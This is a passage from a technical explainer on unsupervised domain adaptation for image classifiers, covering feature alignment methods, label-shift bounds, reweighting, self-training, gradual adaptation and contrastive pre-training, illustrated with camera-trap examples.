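The MMD between source and target can be small even when the source lacks some kinds of image found in the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows this with two constructed problems. In the first, the source covers the whole target but in different proportions. In the second, the source has hardly any data in part of the target. The MMD is smaller in the second problem, although only the first provides labels for every kind of target image. An alignment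 penalty would therefore be larger in the first problem, which needs alignment less.

### Comparing features class by class

All of these methods compare the features of whole domains, ignoring class. The distributions can therefore match even when target coyotes line up with source foxes and target foxes with source coyotes. Class-conditional methods try to prevent this by comparing foxes with foxes and coyotes with coyotes. Because target images have no labels, these methods use the classifier's predictions instead.

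The conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), which Long and colleagues published in 2018, changes what the domain head receives. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, describe its input as the outer product of predictions and features, which means every predicted probability multiplied by every feature. If a picture has features (2, 5) and the label head gives it a 90% probability of being a fox and 10% of being a coyote, the domain head receives

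(0.9 × 2, 0.9 × 5, 0.1 × 2, 0.1 × 5) = (1.8, 4.5, 0.2, 0.5)

When a prediction is confident, almost all of the information is in the part of the vector for the predicted class. The domain head can then detect that "fox" features differ between the domains even when the overall feature distributions match. This depends on accurate predictions, because if the label head confidently classifies the target's coyotes as foxes, CDAN aligns them with the source foxes.

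### Redrawing source images in the target's style

A method can also align the images themselves. It redraws each labelled source image to look like a target image, keeps the label, and trains a classifier on the redrawn images.

CyCADA, which Hoffman and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with GANs. One network redraws source images in the target's style, and a discriminator learns to tell the redrawn images from real target images. Another network translates in the opposite direction. To keep the content intact, training penalises the difference between an original image x and its version after a round trip:

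‖G_back(G_target(x)) − x‖

A classifier trained on the source images must also give the same prediction for an image before and after it is redrawn. CyCADA combines this redrawing with feature alignment.

A discriminator in pixel space is sensitive to class frequencies too. If 90% of the target pictures are empty frames, the translation network can make its output more typical of the target by erasing the animal, leaving a picture of bare grass labeled "ocelot". The penalties on the round trip and on changed predictions discourage this but do not rule it out.

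Recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In the 2026 method of Qi and colleagues, the starting point is a pre-trained model that compresses a picture into a numerical code v_0. During training the code is mixed with random noise ε,

v = √a · v_0 + √(1 − a) · ε

and the model learns to predict ε from v. The pre-trained weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a small add-on with two settings, one for the source domain and one for the target. The model also receives a text and ten vectors computed from the picture. The text names the class for source pictures and is just "An image" for target pictures.

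To create a training image, Qi and colleagues combine the class name and the ten vectors of a source image with the target setting. They start either from pure noise or from a noisy code that would approximately reproduce the source image. They give the new image the source image's label, although they do not assume it is always right. They then train a classifier on the new images, applying an existing adaptation loss to the unlabelled target images.

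With one such loss, minimum class confusion, the redrawn pictures raised average accuracy on Office-Home from 72.2% to 76.3%. Pictures generated from pure noise alone raised it only to 73.5%, so most of the gain depended on redrawing existing source pictures. On VisDA-2017, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.5%, and pictures generated from pure noise alone gave nearly all of the increase. The improvement over the best earlier diffusion method on each collection was between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

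Accuracy depends heavily on the number of generated pictures. For adaptation from art to clip art, it was 40.2% with 10 generated pictures per class, 50.5% with 25 and 57.8% with 50. Minimum class confusion reached 56.8% without any generated pictures, so using only 10 or 25 per class was worse than using none.

Because Qi and colleagues choose how many pictures to generate for each class, nothing in their method pushes it to erase animals. But it probably does little about shortcuts, because the ten vectors carry details of the source picture into the new one. If every source ocelot stands by a stream, the redrawn ocelots may well too.

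### When the class frequencies differ

Suppose 50% of the source images and 90% of the target images are positive. Assume that training succeeds completely, so that the features have the same distribution in both domains and the classifier makes no errors on source images. The classifier then labels half of the source images positive. Its output depends only on the features, so it also labels half of the target images positive. Even if all of those are positive, another 40% of the target images are positive and get the wrong label, so the target error is at least 40%.

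Imperfect alignment allows a lower error. If the share of images with any given set of features can differ by up to ten percentage points between the domains, the classifier can label up to 60% of target images positive, and the minimum error falls to 30%. The features must retain some information about the domain for the classifier to be right in both.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version for two classes. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Write Y for the labels and Z for the features. If the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do, then

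err_S + err_T ≥ ½ · ( d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) )²

The proof goes from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, and then to the true target labels. The distance between the two sets of true labels cannot exceed the sum of these three steps. The first and last steps are at most √err_S and √err_T. The middle step is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), because computing predictions from features cannot increase the distance. Squaring and rearranging gives the bound.

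For the example with 50% and 90% positives, perfect alignment and no source error, the formula gives a target error of at least 7%. Direct counting gives at least 40%, so the bound can be very loose. Unlike direct counting, though, the bound also covers imperfect alignment, using the same kind of distance that DANN's domain loss approximates. Zhao and colleagues also show that the bound still applies when the two domains have separate feature extractors.

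They conclude that better alignment "will only increase the target error" when class frequencies differ. This claim is stronger than the bound supports. The lowest possible combined error rises as the features become more alike, but a model whose error is far above that minimum can still improve through partial alignment.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits: MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (digits from American mail) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept increasing. The frequencies of the digits differed between the collections, but the decline alone does not prove that this difference caused it.

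Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, isolated the effect of class frequencies. They used MNIST for both domains, but each digit made up 10% of the source images and between 5% and 20% of the target images. The source-only model classified 99% of the target images correctly, compared with 67% for DANN. A looser method, which relies on the features forming clusters, reached 97%. Only the class frequencies differed between the domains, so DANN's alignment caused the drop in accuracy.

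### Perfect alignment of the wrong images

Alignment can fail just as badly when the class frequencies are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number. Source images are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −½. Target images are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 1½. A classifier that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ classifies every image in both domains correctly.

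If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value, both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are perfectly aligned. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any label a classifier gives to a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the source and target errors sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target image wrong.

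The λ term in the upper bound is 0 for the original values but 1 for the features. The lower bound is zero because half the images in each domain have label 1, so it doesn't indicate the problem. A different extractor could have mapped each target value x to 2 − x, which would align the features equally well and allow one classifier to label every image correctly. The source labels and unlabelled target images provide no basis for choosing this extractor over the harmful one.

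Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, express the general problem as a pair of bounds:

| err_T − mismatch | ≤ err_S + D

D is the distance between the two feature distributions. The mismatch is how often the same features have different correct labels in the two domains. When training brings err_S and D close to zero, the target error is almost equal to the mismatch, which training does not measure.

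The same thing can happen with backgrounds. Johansson and colleagues describe a problem with two variables that can stand for the animal and its surroundings. Suppose all the coyotes at the old cameras stand in scrub and all the foxes in woodland, the reverse is true at the new cameras, and both species are equally common everywhere. An extractor that keeps only the animal produces the same feature distribution in both domains, and the label head makes no errors. An extractor that keeps only the background also produces the same distribution in both domains, since half the pictures in each show scrub, and the label head makes no errors on the source. The training objective is zero in both cases, but the classifier that uses the background gets every target picture wrong.

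A domain head can discourage the classifier from using a background feature only if that background is more common in one domain than in the other. Backgrounds may often differ in this way at new camera sites, and alignment could then help remove the shortcut. But it could also strengthen the shortcut by making stream banks with cattle look like stream banks with ocelots.

Siry and colleagues tested a similar conflict by adding a grey pixel to photographs of objects. The pixel's position and the kind of object both indicated the label in the source images, but only the position did in the target images. A network trained from random weights classified 95% of the target images correctly without adaptation and 99% with DANN. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet did worse, probably because pre-training had made the objects easier to use than a single pixel. For these networks, DANN hardly improved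 on training with source images alone. The test is deliberately artificial, and the misleading cue is the object, which is usually the cue a classifier should use.

Alignment can also remove information that only the target needs. Suppose coat colour is enough to identify every fox at the old cameras, but many pictures from the new cameras are infrared, and the only reliable clue is the shape of the muzzle. If the new cameras also record muzzles more sharply, muzzle features reveal the domain, so the domain head pushes the extractor to drop them. The source label loss does not prevent this, because colour is enough to classify the source images.

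Johansson and colleagues explain this by noting that an extractor can map different images to the same features z. P(y|z) is then an average over those images, weighted by how common each one is in the domain. Even if every image has the same correct label in both domains, P(y|z) can differ between them because the weights differ. In general, only an extractor that keeps all the information in the image avoids this. They therefore suggest adding a loss that requires the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, although this would also keep information about the camera.

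Their own experiment, however, points to a different cause for DANN's errors. With MNIST as the source, DANN's target accuracy fell steadily as they removed more digits from the target. But when they kept DANN's features and trained a new label head with target labels, accuracy was nearly as high as for a network trained entirely on labelled target images. The features still contained the information needed to classify the target images, but DANN's own label head was wrong for the target.

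### Reweighting the classes before aligning

Tachet des Combes and colleagues answer the problem of class frequencies with an assumption they call *generalised label shift*. It requires only the features of each class, and not the images themselves, to have the same distribution in both domains:

P_S(z | y) = P_T(z | y) for every class y

An infrared fox and a flash-lit fox may look very different as pictures, as long as their features do not.

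If the assumption holds, weighting each source image by w_y = P_T(y)/P_S(y), where y is its class, makes the source features match the target features. The method applies these weights in the domain loss. In the example with 50% and 90% positives, a positive source image gets a weight of 1.8 and a negative one a weight of 0.2. The weighted source then has 90% positives, and aligning it with the target no longer forces the classifier to misclassify 40% of the target images.

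To find the weights, Tachet des Combes and colleagues adapt the equations for ordinary label shift, with C for the confusion matrix and μ for the average predictions on target images. After each pass through the data they solve

minimise ½ ‖μ − C w‖², with w ≥ 0 and Σ w_y P_S(y) = 1

and move the current weights halfway towards the solution. The constraints prevent the negative weights that direct inversion of C can produce.

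If the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the highest error rate of any class in the source. But features that are identical for every image also satisfy this assumption, so it is useful only together with a low source error. Training also matches only the weighted mixtures of features across classes, not the features within each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the mixtures is enough if the features form separate groups, with each class in the same group in both domains, but this condition is close to assuming that adaptation has already worked.

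Otherwise, the classes can be misaligned even when the mixtures match perfectly, as in Zhao and colleagues' interval example. The class frequencies there are equal in the source and target, so all the weights are correctly estimated as 1, but label 1 occupies opposite halves of the interval in the two domains.

The weight estimation can also reproduce its own errors. Suppose 90% of the target is positive, but DANN has already aligned the features with all weights at 1. The classifier then calls half the target positive, just as it does in the source, and the equations again give weights of 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not converge to the true weights. The method needs reasonable predictions on the target before alignment distorts them.

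They tested the method on 100 transfers between MNIST and USPS with different subsets of digits. Weighting improved DANN in all of them, by 6.6 points on average, and CDAN in 94, by 2.3 points. Gains were larger where class frequencies differed more. They also made the classes uneven in standard benchmarks by keeping only 30% of the source images for half of the classes:

| Target accuracy with uneven source classes | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
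|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 51.3% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 51.8% | 52.9% |
| DANN with estimated weights | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| DANN with the true weights | 60.9% | 62.1% |

Each method's figure is its best target accuracy at any point during training, which an agency without target labels could not identify. DANN's accuracy on the uneven digit collections fell after a few passes through the data, while the weighted version kept improving, so using the peak probably favours plain DANN. Applying the weights to the domain loss alone gave almost the entire improvement on those digits, from 83.2% to 94.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that aligning unequal classes had caused the errors.

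### Mislabelled images from the target

Mehra and colleagues tried to produce the worst case. They added wrongly labelled images to the source data, equal in number to 10% of the target set, and then ran standard adaptation methods. For digits, each wrong label was the next digit up, so a one was labelled as a two.

The origin of the added images made a great difference. When they came from the source domain, accuracy mostly fell by a few points, because thousands of correctly labelled source images outweighed them. When they came from the target domain, the methods collapsed:

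| Transfer from MNIST to USPS | Clean data | Mislabelled source images added | Mislabelled target images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 92.2% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| CDAN | 93.9% | 92.1% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 1% is far below the 10% expected from guessing. The networks had learned a consistent but wrong correspondence, matching the ones in the target to the twos in the source. Fitting the wrongly labelled images pulled each group of target images towards the wrong class, and the alignment loss was low once the groups overlapped.

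Results on Office-31 were less extreme. DANN's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 63.2% in the transfer from Amazon pictures to webcam pictures, and from 64.7% to 17.6% in the transfer from SLR photographs to Amazon pictures. Mehra and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to pre-training on ImageNet. Weighting the classes did not prevent the damage, as the weighted version of DANN fell from 68.4% to 15.7% in the SLR-to-Amazon transfer.

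In another experiment, the added images looked like source images with a faint target image blended in. With a 10% blend, DANN's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 7.2% when the target was MNIST-M, a version of MNIST with colour photographs behind the digits. CDAN was more resistant in some transfers. With a 30% blend, it reached 88.7% from MNIST to USPS, while DANN reached 39.3%. Mehra and colleagues explain that CDAN's predictions on the target were mostly correct, which helped it keep the right classes together.

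These results show that a classifier can have low source error and good alignment yet fail almost completely on target images. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens by accident, because an attacker who supplies false labels for target images breaks the rules of UDA. A source-only model trained on the same data would probably suffer too, so alignment is probably not the only cause of the collapse. A similar failure could still happen by accident if, for instance, an agency mixed a batch of pictures from the new cameras, labelled with a shifted species list, into its training data.

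### Why alignment often works anyway

DANN and similar methods usually beat the source-only model on standard benchmarks, and the bounds do not explain why they rarely produce the harmful alignments. Siry and colleagues attribute this success to *inductive biases*, the tendencies that determine how a network treats images unlike those it was trained on. Pre-training, the network's architecture and the distortions applied to training images contribute to these biases.

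Their experiments changed one of these factors at a time. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales the network's internal values, raised DANN's accuracy from 4% to 95% in a transfer from MNIST to the same digits with inverted colours. When the target digits were shifted, rotated and resized, averaging the features over all positions in the image raised accuracy from 48% to 95%. In a transfer from MNIST to house numbers, randomly changing the colours of the training images raised accuracy from 15% to 60%. DANN's loss functions were the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the network or the training images.

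Pre-training had the largest effect on accuracy on Office-31. Siry et al. took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and, without training it further, gave each webcam picture the most common label among its 50 nearest Amazon pictures. This was right 91% of the time. On the same transfer, DANN reached 33% without pre-training and 84% with it, while the pre-trained source-only model reached 88%. Qi et al. and Tachet des Combes et al. found that DANN raised average accuracy on Office-31 by five or six points, so its lower accuracy than the source-only model here may be due to the implementation.

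This suggests that alignment helps when most target foxes already lie closer to the source foxes than to the source coyotes, because pulling the two domains together then moves them toward the source foxes. If they start out closer to the coyotes, the same training moves them toward the coyotes instead. Siry and colleagues had earlier found that the source-only model's accuracy on the target predicts whether alignment will succeed, which fits this account. The account also implies that alignment is least reliable where the source-only model is least accurate, which is where the agency has the most to gain.

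Siry and colleagues also tried to learn a suitable bias from data. They searched for starting weights from which ordinary training on photographs of ten kinds of object would produce a classifier that also recognises quick doodles of them. On new kinds of object, classifiers trained from these weights reached 54% accuracy, compared with 19% for DANN and 30% for DANN starting from a classifier pre-trained on other objects. The search required labelled photographs and doodles of 200 other kinds of object, so only an agency that already has labels for some species at its new cameras could use this method.

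## Training on the target images themselves

DANN uses the target images only to compare the two domains, and all the class labels come from the source. A network can also train on the target images directly. In *self-training*, a model labels the target images and then learns from those labels. In *self-supervised pre-training*, the network first solves an auxiliary task that needs no human labels, such as working out which way up a picture is. Self-training can correct scattered mistakes in the source-only model's labels, but it usually preserves systematic mistakes, such as those caused by a shortcut.

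### Three ways of making pseudo-labels

Self-training adds a term for the target images to the ordinary training loss:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i) + λ · (1/m) Σ 1[q_j ≥ τ] · ℓ(h(x′_j), ỹ_j)

For each target image x′_j, the pseudo-label ỹ_j is the class to which the model assigns the highest probability, and q_j is that probability. The bracket is 1 if q_j reaches the *confidence threshold* τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.95, an image that the model classifies as a fox with probability 0.8 has no effect on training. The number λ sets how much the target images count.

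A high confidence threshold leaves fewer but more accurate labels, provided that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy on images from the new cameras as on images from the old ones. But the images that pass tend to resemble source images already, and the model has the least to learn from them.

*Pseudo-Label*, which Lee proposed in 2013, uses the network's current weights to make new labels for every batch. Most early labels are wrong, so λ, the weight on the loss from these labels, starts at zero and grows. In their WILDS implementation, Sagawa and colleagues added a confidence threshold and had λ reach its full value after 40% of the training steps.

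*FixMatch*, which Sohn and colleagues published in 2020, has the network label a slightly altered version of each target picture, such as a mirror image, and then trains it to give the same label to a heavily distorted version. Suppose the network assigns "fox" a probability of 0.97 for the mirror image, but only 0.60 after the colours are changed and a grey square is placed over the legs. The loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51, and training raises the 0.60. FixMatch keeps λ constant because few pictures pass the threshold at first, so the target term starts small anyway.

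*Noisy Student*, by Xie and colleagues (2020), makes its labels much less often:

1. Train a teacher network on the source images until it stops improving.
2. Let the teacher label all the target images once.
3. Train a student network on the source labels and these fixed pseudo-labels, with heavily distorted images and with half of the final features switched off at random.
4. Use the student as the next teacher and repeat.

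In Pseudo-Label and FixMatch, one bad update can change the labels in the next batch. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this does harm, because Noisy Student beat the source-only model on their tissue and satellite images while FixMatch and Pseudo-Label did not. The comparison only suggests this explanation, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as Noisy Student's lack of a threshold.

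### Why a model would change its mind

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) shows that training a model on its own labels need not change its predictions, since they already match those labels. A linear classifier can lower its loss by scaling up all its weights, which raises its confidence without changing any prediction. If the labels are probabilities instead of definite classes, the new model can minimize the loss by copying the old one exactly.

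Training therefore has to include something that pushes the model towards a different solution, such as regularisation, which limits the size of the weights or adds noise. A classifier with limited weights can reach high confidence only if its boundary lies well away from the images, so training moves the boundary into a gap between groups of images. This improves the classifier if the gap separates foxes from coyotes.

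FixMatch's distortions can also correct wrong pseudo-labels, because the network is trained to give the same label to pictures that look different. Suppose a teacher network has labelled 90 of 100 target foxes correctly and called the other ten coyotes. If small distortions connect all the foxes in a chain, a network that always gives neighbouring pictures the same label must give all 100 the same label. Choosing "fox" contradicts only ten pseudo-labels, compared with 90 for "coyote", so training leads to "fox" and corrects the ten errors. If the distortions don't connect the ten mislabelled pictures to the others, the network can keep calling them coyotes without increasing its training loss.

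*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) rules out such islands by assumption. In plain words, any small group of fox pictures must have neighbours among the other fox pictures. Formally, for every small enough set V of images of class k,

P_k(N(V)) ≥ c · P_k(V), with c > 1

where P_k is the distribution of images of class k and N(V) is the set V together with its neighbours. The paper calls this property *expansion* and proves that self-training can then reach high accuracy if it also penalises inconsistent answers. The classes must be separate as well, as *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, explains. If the chain of neighbours ran on from the foxes to the coyotes, a consistent network would have to give both species the same label.

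### Small steps

Sometimes the target differs too much from the source for the first pseudo-labels to be any good, but pictures from in between exist. *Gradual self-training* starts from a source model h_0 and goes through the intermediate domains in order. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step as

h_t = the classifier h that minimises Σ ℓ(h(x), h_{t−1}(x)), summed over the images of domain t

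In a simple example, a single feature lies between −3 and −1 for source coyotes and between 1 and 3 for source foxes, with the boundary at 0. Each year a change in the camera adds 0.9 to every value. After one year the highest coyote value is −0.1 and the lowest fox value is 1.9, so the old boundary still labels every animal correctly, and retraining on these labels can move the boundary to the middle of the gap, at 0.9. Two more yearly rounds move it to 2.7, again without errors. If an agency waits three years before retraining, its coyotes lie between −0.3 and 1.7, and the old boundary mislabels 85% of them as foxes, so the labels can't be used to locate the real gap.

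Kumar and colleagues turn this into a theorem for linear classifiers. It needs the classes to stay separable at every step, although the best boundary may move, and the class frequencies must not change. No image may move further in one step than the classifier's *margin*, the distance it tries to keep between its boundary and the images. Formally, if R is the limit on the length of the weight vector, the margin is 1/R, and the largest movement ρ within either class must satisfy ρ < 1/R. Write L for a loss that is 0 for an image on the correct side and outside the margin, rises as the image nears the boundary, and is never more than 1. Then one step gives

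L_new ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L_old + α* + a term that shrinks with more images

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves on the new domain.

If the images move by half the margin, the factor is 4. A loss of 1% could then grow to 4% after one step and 64% after three, even with α* = 0 and unlimited images. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss doubles every two steps, so short steps help, but a long series of them can still lead to a large loss. They also prove that if each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud, then with unlimited images and a good enough start, the method finds the best classifier at every step and errors don't build up.

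Their main experiment used portraits of American high school seniors, which the network had to classify by gender. The labelled source was the first 2,000 portraits, from 1905 to 1935, and the target was 2,000 portraits from 1969 to 1973. Another 14,000 portraits, all unlabelled, came from the years in between. A network that was 98% accurate on new portraits from the early years was 75% accurate on the target. In a second experiment, they rotated MNIST digits by at most 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target.

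| Target accuracy | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the target only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

Pooling the intermediate images helped much less than using them in order, so the improvement does not come just from having more data. In a separate comparison, switching off regularisation lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits, and the gap for digits stayed large with ten times as many images.

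"Gradual" here means that the images themselves change a little at a time. Kumar and colleagues also tried intermediate sets that mixed upright digits with an increasing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The mix changed slowly from set to set, but no digits were rotated by angles in between. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, about the same as direct self-training. For an agency, slow changes in vegetation or a lens that gets dirtier every month might qualify, but replacing old cameras with infrared ones a few at a time would not, nor would moving to a new reserve.

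### A background model that labels its own mistakes

At the site where foxes live in scrub, the background classifier from the earlier example is right for 100 of every 1,000 pictures. Suppose we use it to label 1,000 pictures and then train on those labels. The background predicts the labels perfectly, so the model reaches zero loss without correcting any of the 900 errors. The classifier that uses the animal, and is right 90% of the time, would agree with only 180 of the labels. If the source model had relied partly on the animal, retraining would tend to remove that reliance.

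The threshold does not help. The background matched the species in 95% of the source pictures, so a model that relies on it can be about 95% confident in both scrub and woodland, and all its labels pass a threshold of 0.9. Having mostly correct labels is not enough either. If background and species agreed in 70% of the target pictures, the pseudo-labels would still all match the background, and the other 30% would stay wrong. Recolouring or slightly shifting a picture of a fox in scrub does not remove the scrub, so the picture's neighbours mostly have the same wrong label.

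This is an extreme case of *confirmation bias*, in which a model's mistakes become training labels and the next model repeats them with more confidence. Suppose the model mislabels a fox as a coyote with probability 0.92, below the threshold of 0.95. Training on similar mistakes that passed the threshold may raise this probability to 0.97, and the picture would then be added to the training data with the wrong label.

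Even before adaptation begins, a model's confidence can be a poor indicator of which pseudo-labels are correct. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked the pseudo-labels for two Office-Home transfers, art to clip art and clip art to art. The source-only model's labels were right for 46.2% of all target pictures and for 45.8% of those it was confident about. In these transfers, a confidence threshold would have discarded data without lowering the error rate.

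Wrong labels do the most harm to rare classes. Say a batch of 10,000 target pictures contains 9,000 empty frames and 100 ocelots. The model confidently labels 10 of the ocelots correctly, but it also confidently labels 45 of the empty frames as ocelots. Those 45 errors are a small share of the 8,000 confident labels, but they make up most of the 55 "ocelot" labels, so the next model will learn what an ocelot looks like mostly from pictures of empty grass. Lowering the confidence threshold for rare species would add more real ocelots, but probably more empty frames too.

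Some methods push the model to predict all classes equally often, to keep common classes from dominating its predictions. Tang and colleagues include such a term in their loss. This may suit a benchmark with balanced classes, but at a camera where nine in ten frames are empty, it would reward the model for predicting animals in empty frames.

Unlabelled images may also belong to none of the known classes. Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2019), in *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction*, point out that common benchmarks don't test for this problem. The unlabelled target images in VisDA-2017 and DomainNet come only from the known classes, and those in VisDA-2017 are even cropped around the object. Tejankar and Pirsiavash added images from other classes to the unlabelled data, for example by using all 345 DomainNet categories for a 126-class task. They report that the leading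 methods lost a lot of accuracy and that their own method, which relies on an auxiliary task, lost less.

### Learning from pictures without class labels

The auxiliary task in that method is to predict rotations. A program turns each target picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to say which. The program knows the answer, so nobody has to label anything. The network has one final layer f for the classes and another, r, for the angle, and it shares everything below them:

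L = λ_s Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ_r Σ ℓ(r(rotate(x′_j, a)), a)

The idea is that the parts of an object change more between domains than their arrangement does. A car in clip art still has wheels, headlights and a windscreen, but the wheels look different, so the early layers that detect wheels need to adapt. In a second stage, a new network, starting from random weights, learns to reproduce the first network's class probabilities on the target images.

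Tejankar and Pirsiavash tested this mostly with a few labelled target images, so most of their tests were not unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA). With one labelled target image per class, average accuracy over seven transfers in DomainNet was 47.2%, compared with 40.0% for a network that used only the labelled images and 40.4% for DANN.

Rotation prediction has shortcuts of its own. A network could use the horizon to find the angle of a camera-trap picture and ignore the animal, or use the letter on the metal token to find the angle of an X-ray. The task makes little sense for satellite pictures, because they have no natural way up.

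More recent methods compare different versions of the same picture. SwAV, by Caron and colleagues (2020), cuts several crops of different sizes from a picture, and flips, recolours and blurs them. It learns clusters of features during training, and trains the network to place all the crops of one picture in the same cluster. DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, trains a student network to match a teacher network's output for another crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. After pre-training, the agency adds a new final layer and fine-tunes the network on the labelled source images.

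Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with other methods in *Connect, Not Collapse*. They pre-trained on unlabelled images from both domains, and none of the methods started from ImageNet weights. Living-17 and Entity-30 are benchmarks built from ImageNet in which the source and target contain different subtypes of each class. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are collections of small photographs.

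| Target accuracy | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 37.7% | 63.3% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| DANN | 45.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| SENTRY, a self-training method | 31.6% | 75.5% | 58.9% | 53.8% |
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 44.9% | 75.1% | 62.0% | 75.4% |

The figures for SENTRY come from the better of two versions, and the source-only model and DANN used the same strong distortions as pre-training. Those distortions explain part of DANN's success, since they raised its accuracy on DomainNet from 38.4% to 45.8%, but they lowered SENTRY's accuracy there from 31.6% to 25.8%. When Shen and colleagues also pre-trained on unlabelled images from other domains, accuracy on DomainNet rose to 51.7%.

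### Clocks, butterflies and connectivity

SwAV's objective does not push source and target features to be similar, and the features do not become domain-invariant. Given images of the same class from two DomainNet domains, a classifier identified the domain with 7.5% error from SwAV's features and 13.6% error from DANN's. Shen and colleagues use a small example to explain why this need not hurt adaptation.

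Suppose there are four pictures: a sketch of a clock, a sketch of a butterfly, a photo of a clock and a photo of a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. Strong distortions can make different pictures look alike. A crop that keeps 8% of the image may show only a curved line, which could belong to either object, and a photo without its colours looks more like a sketch. The *connectivity* of two pictures is the probability that they appear as two distorted versions of the same original. This probability is ρ for a picture paired with itself, α for the same object in different styles, β for different objects in the same style, and γ when both differ.

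The account requires that distortions confuse pictures more easily when only the style or only the object differs than when both do, and that a picture resembles itself most of all:

ρ > max(α, β) and min(α, β) > γ

Shen and colleagues analyse a version of pre-training with the loss

−2 · E[φ(x) · φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x) · φ(x′))²]

Here x and x⁺ are distorted versions of one picture, and x and x′ come from two pictures drawn at random. The loss falls when versions of one picture have similar features and unrelated pictures have features at right angles. Four pictures have four possible patterns of features, which are the eigenvectors of the connectivity matrix. The strength of each pattern is its eigenvalue, which depends on the connectivities. The last column uses the relative values ρ = 10, α = 3, β = 4 and γ = 1.

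| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ | 18 |
| Style | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 10 |
| Object | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 8 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 4 |

A network with room for three features keeps the three strongest and drops the mixed pattern. When it then learns from the labelled sketches, the style feature is the same for all of them and can't help classify them, so the classifier relies on the object feature, which is also correct for photos. The network can still distinguish sketches from photos perfectly, but it stores this information separately from information about the object.

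The "object" and "mixed" patterns are the same for the two sketches, so the source labels cannot show which one the network should keep. Which one it does keep depends on the unlabelled pictures. If α is 1 and γ is 3, the strengths of the two patterns swap, so the network drops the object pattern and the classifier gets every photo wrong.

Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes and many pictures, in a model where pictures are connected at random with these probabilities. The error falls as the number of pictures grows, and falls faster the further α and β lie above γ. To estimate connectivity in real data, they trained classifiers to tell apart distorted pictures from two groups and used the error rate as a measure of overlap. On DomainNet the errors were 27.4% for the same class in different domains, 32.9% for different classes in the same domain and 25.1% when both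 differed, so the condition that α and β exceed γ held, though by a small margin.

Across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in how well pre-training transferred, after an adjustment for how hard each target domain was. This is limited evidence, because two parameters were fitted to only 12 points. An experiment on Living-17 provides better evidence. Pre-training only on pictures whose domain was very easy to recognise, which removed the pictures that connect the domains, gave target accuracy 4 to 16 points lower than pre-training on random subsets of the same size.

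For camera traps, the condition can fail when different species appear against the same background at the old and new sites. If coyotes stand in scrub at the old cameras and foxes stand in scrub at the new ones, a small crop of scrub connects old coyotes with new foxes. When the background fills most of the frame, such crops will be common and γ may exceed α. Pre-training could then favour features that lead the classifier to misidentify species at the new site. Cropping images around the animals, which already helped Beery and colleagues' classifier, should reduce this risk.

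### Pseudo-labels from vision-language models

A teacher that was not trained on the source data might not share the source model's mistakes. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore take pseudo-labels partly from CLIP, using prompts such as "a photo of a fox". Co-learn-V, from 2025, computes a typical feature vector for each class in the target domain and uses CLIP's predictions to improve it.

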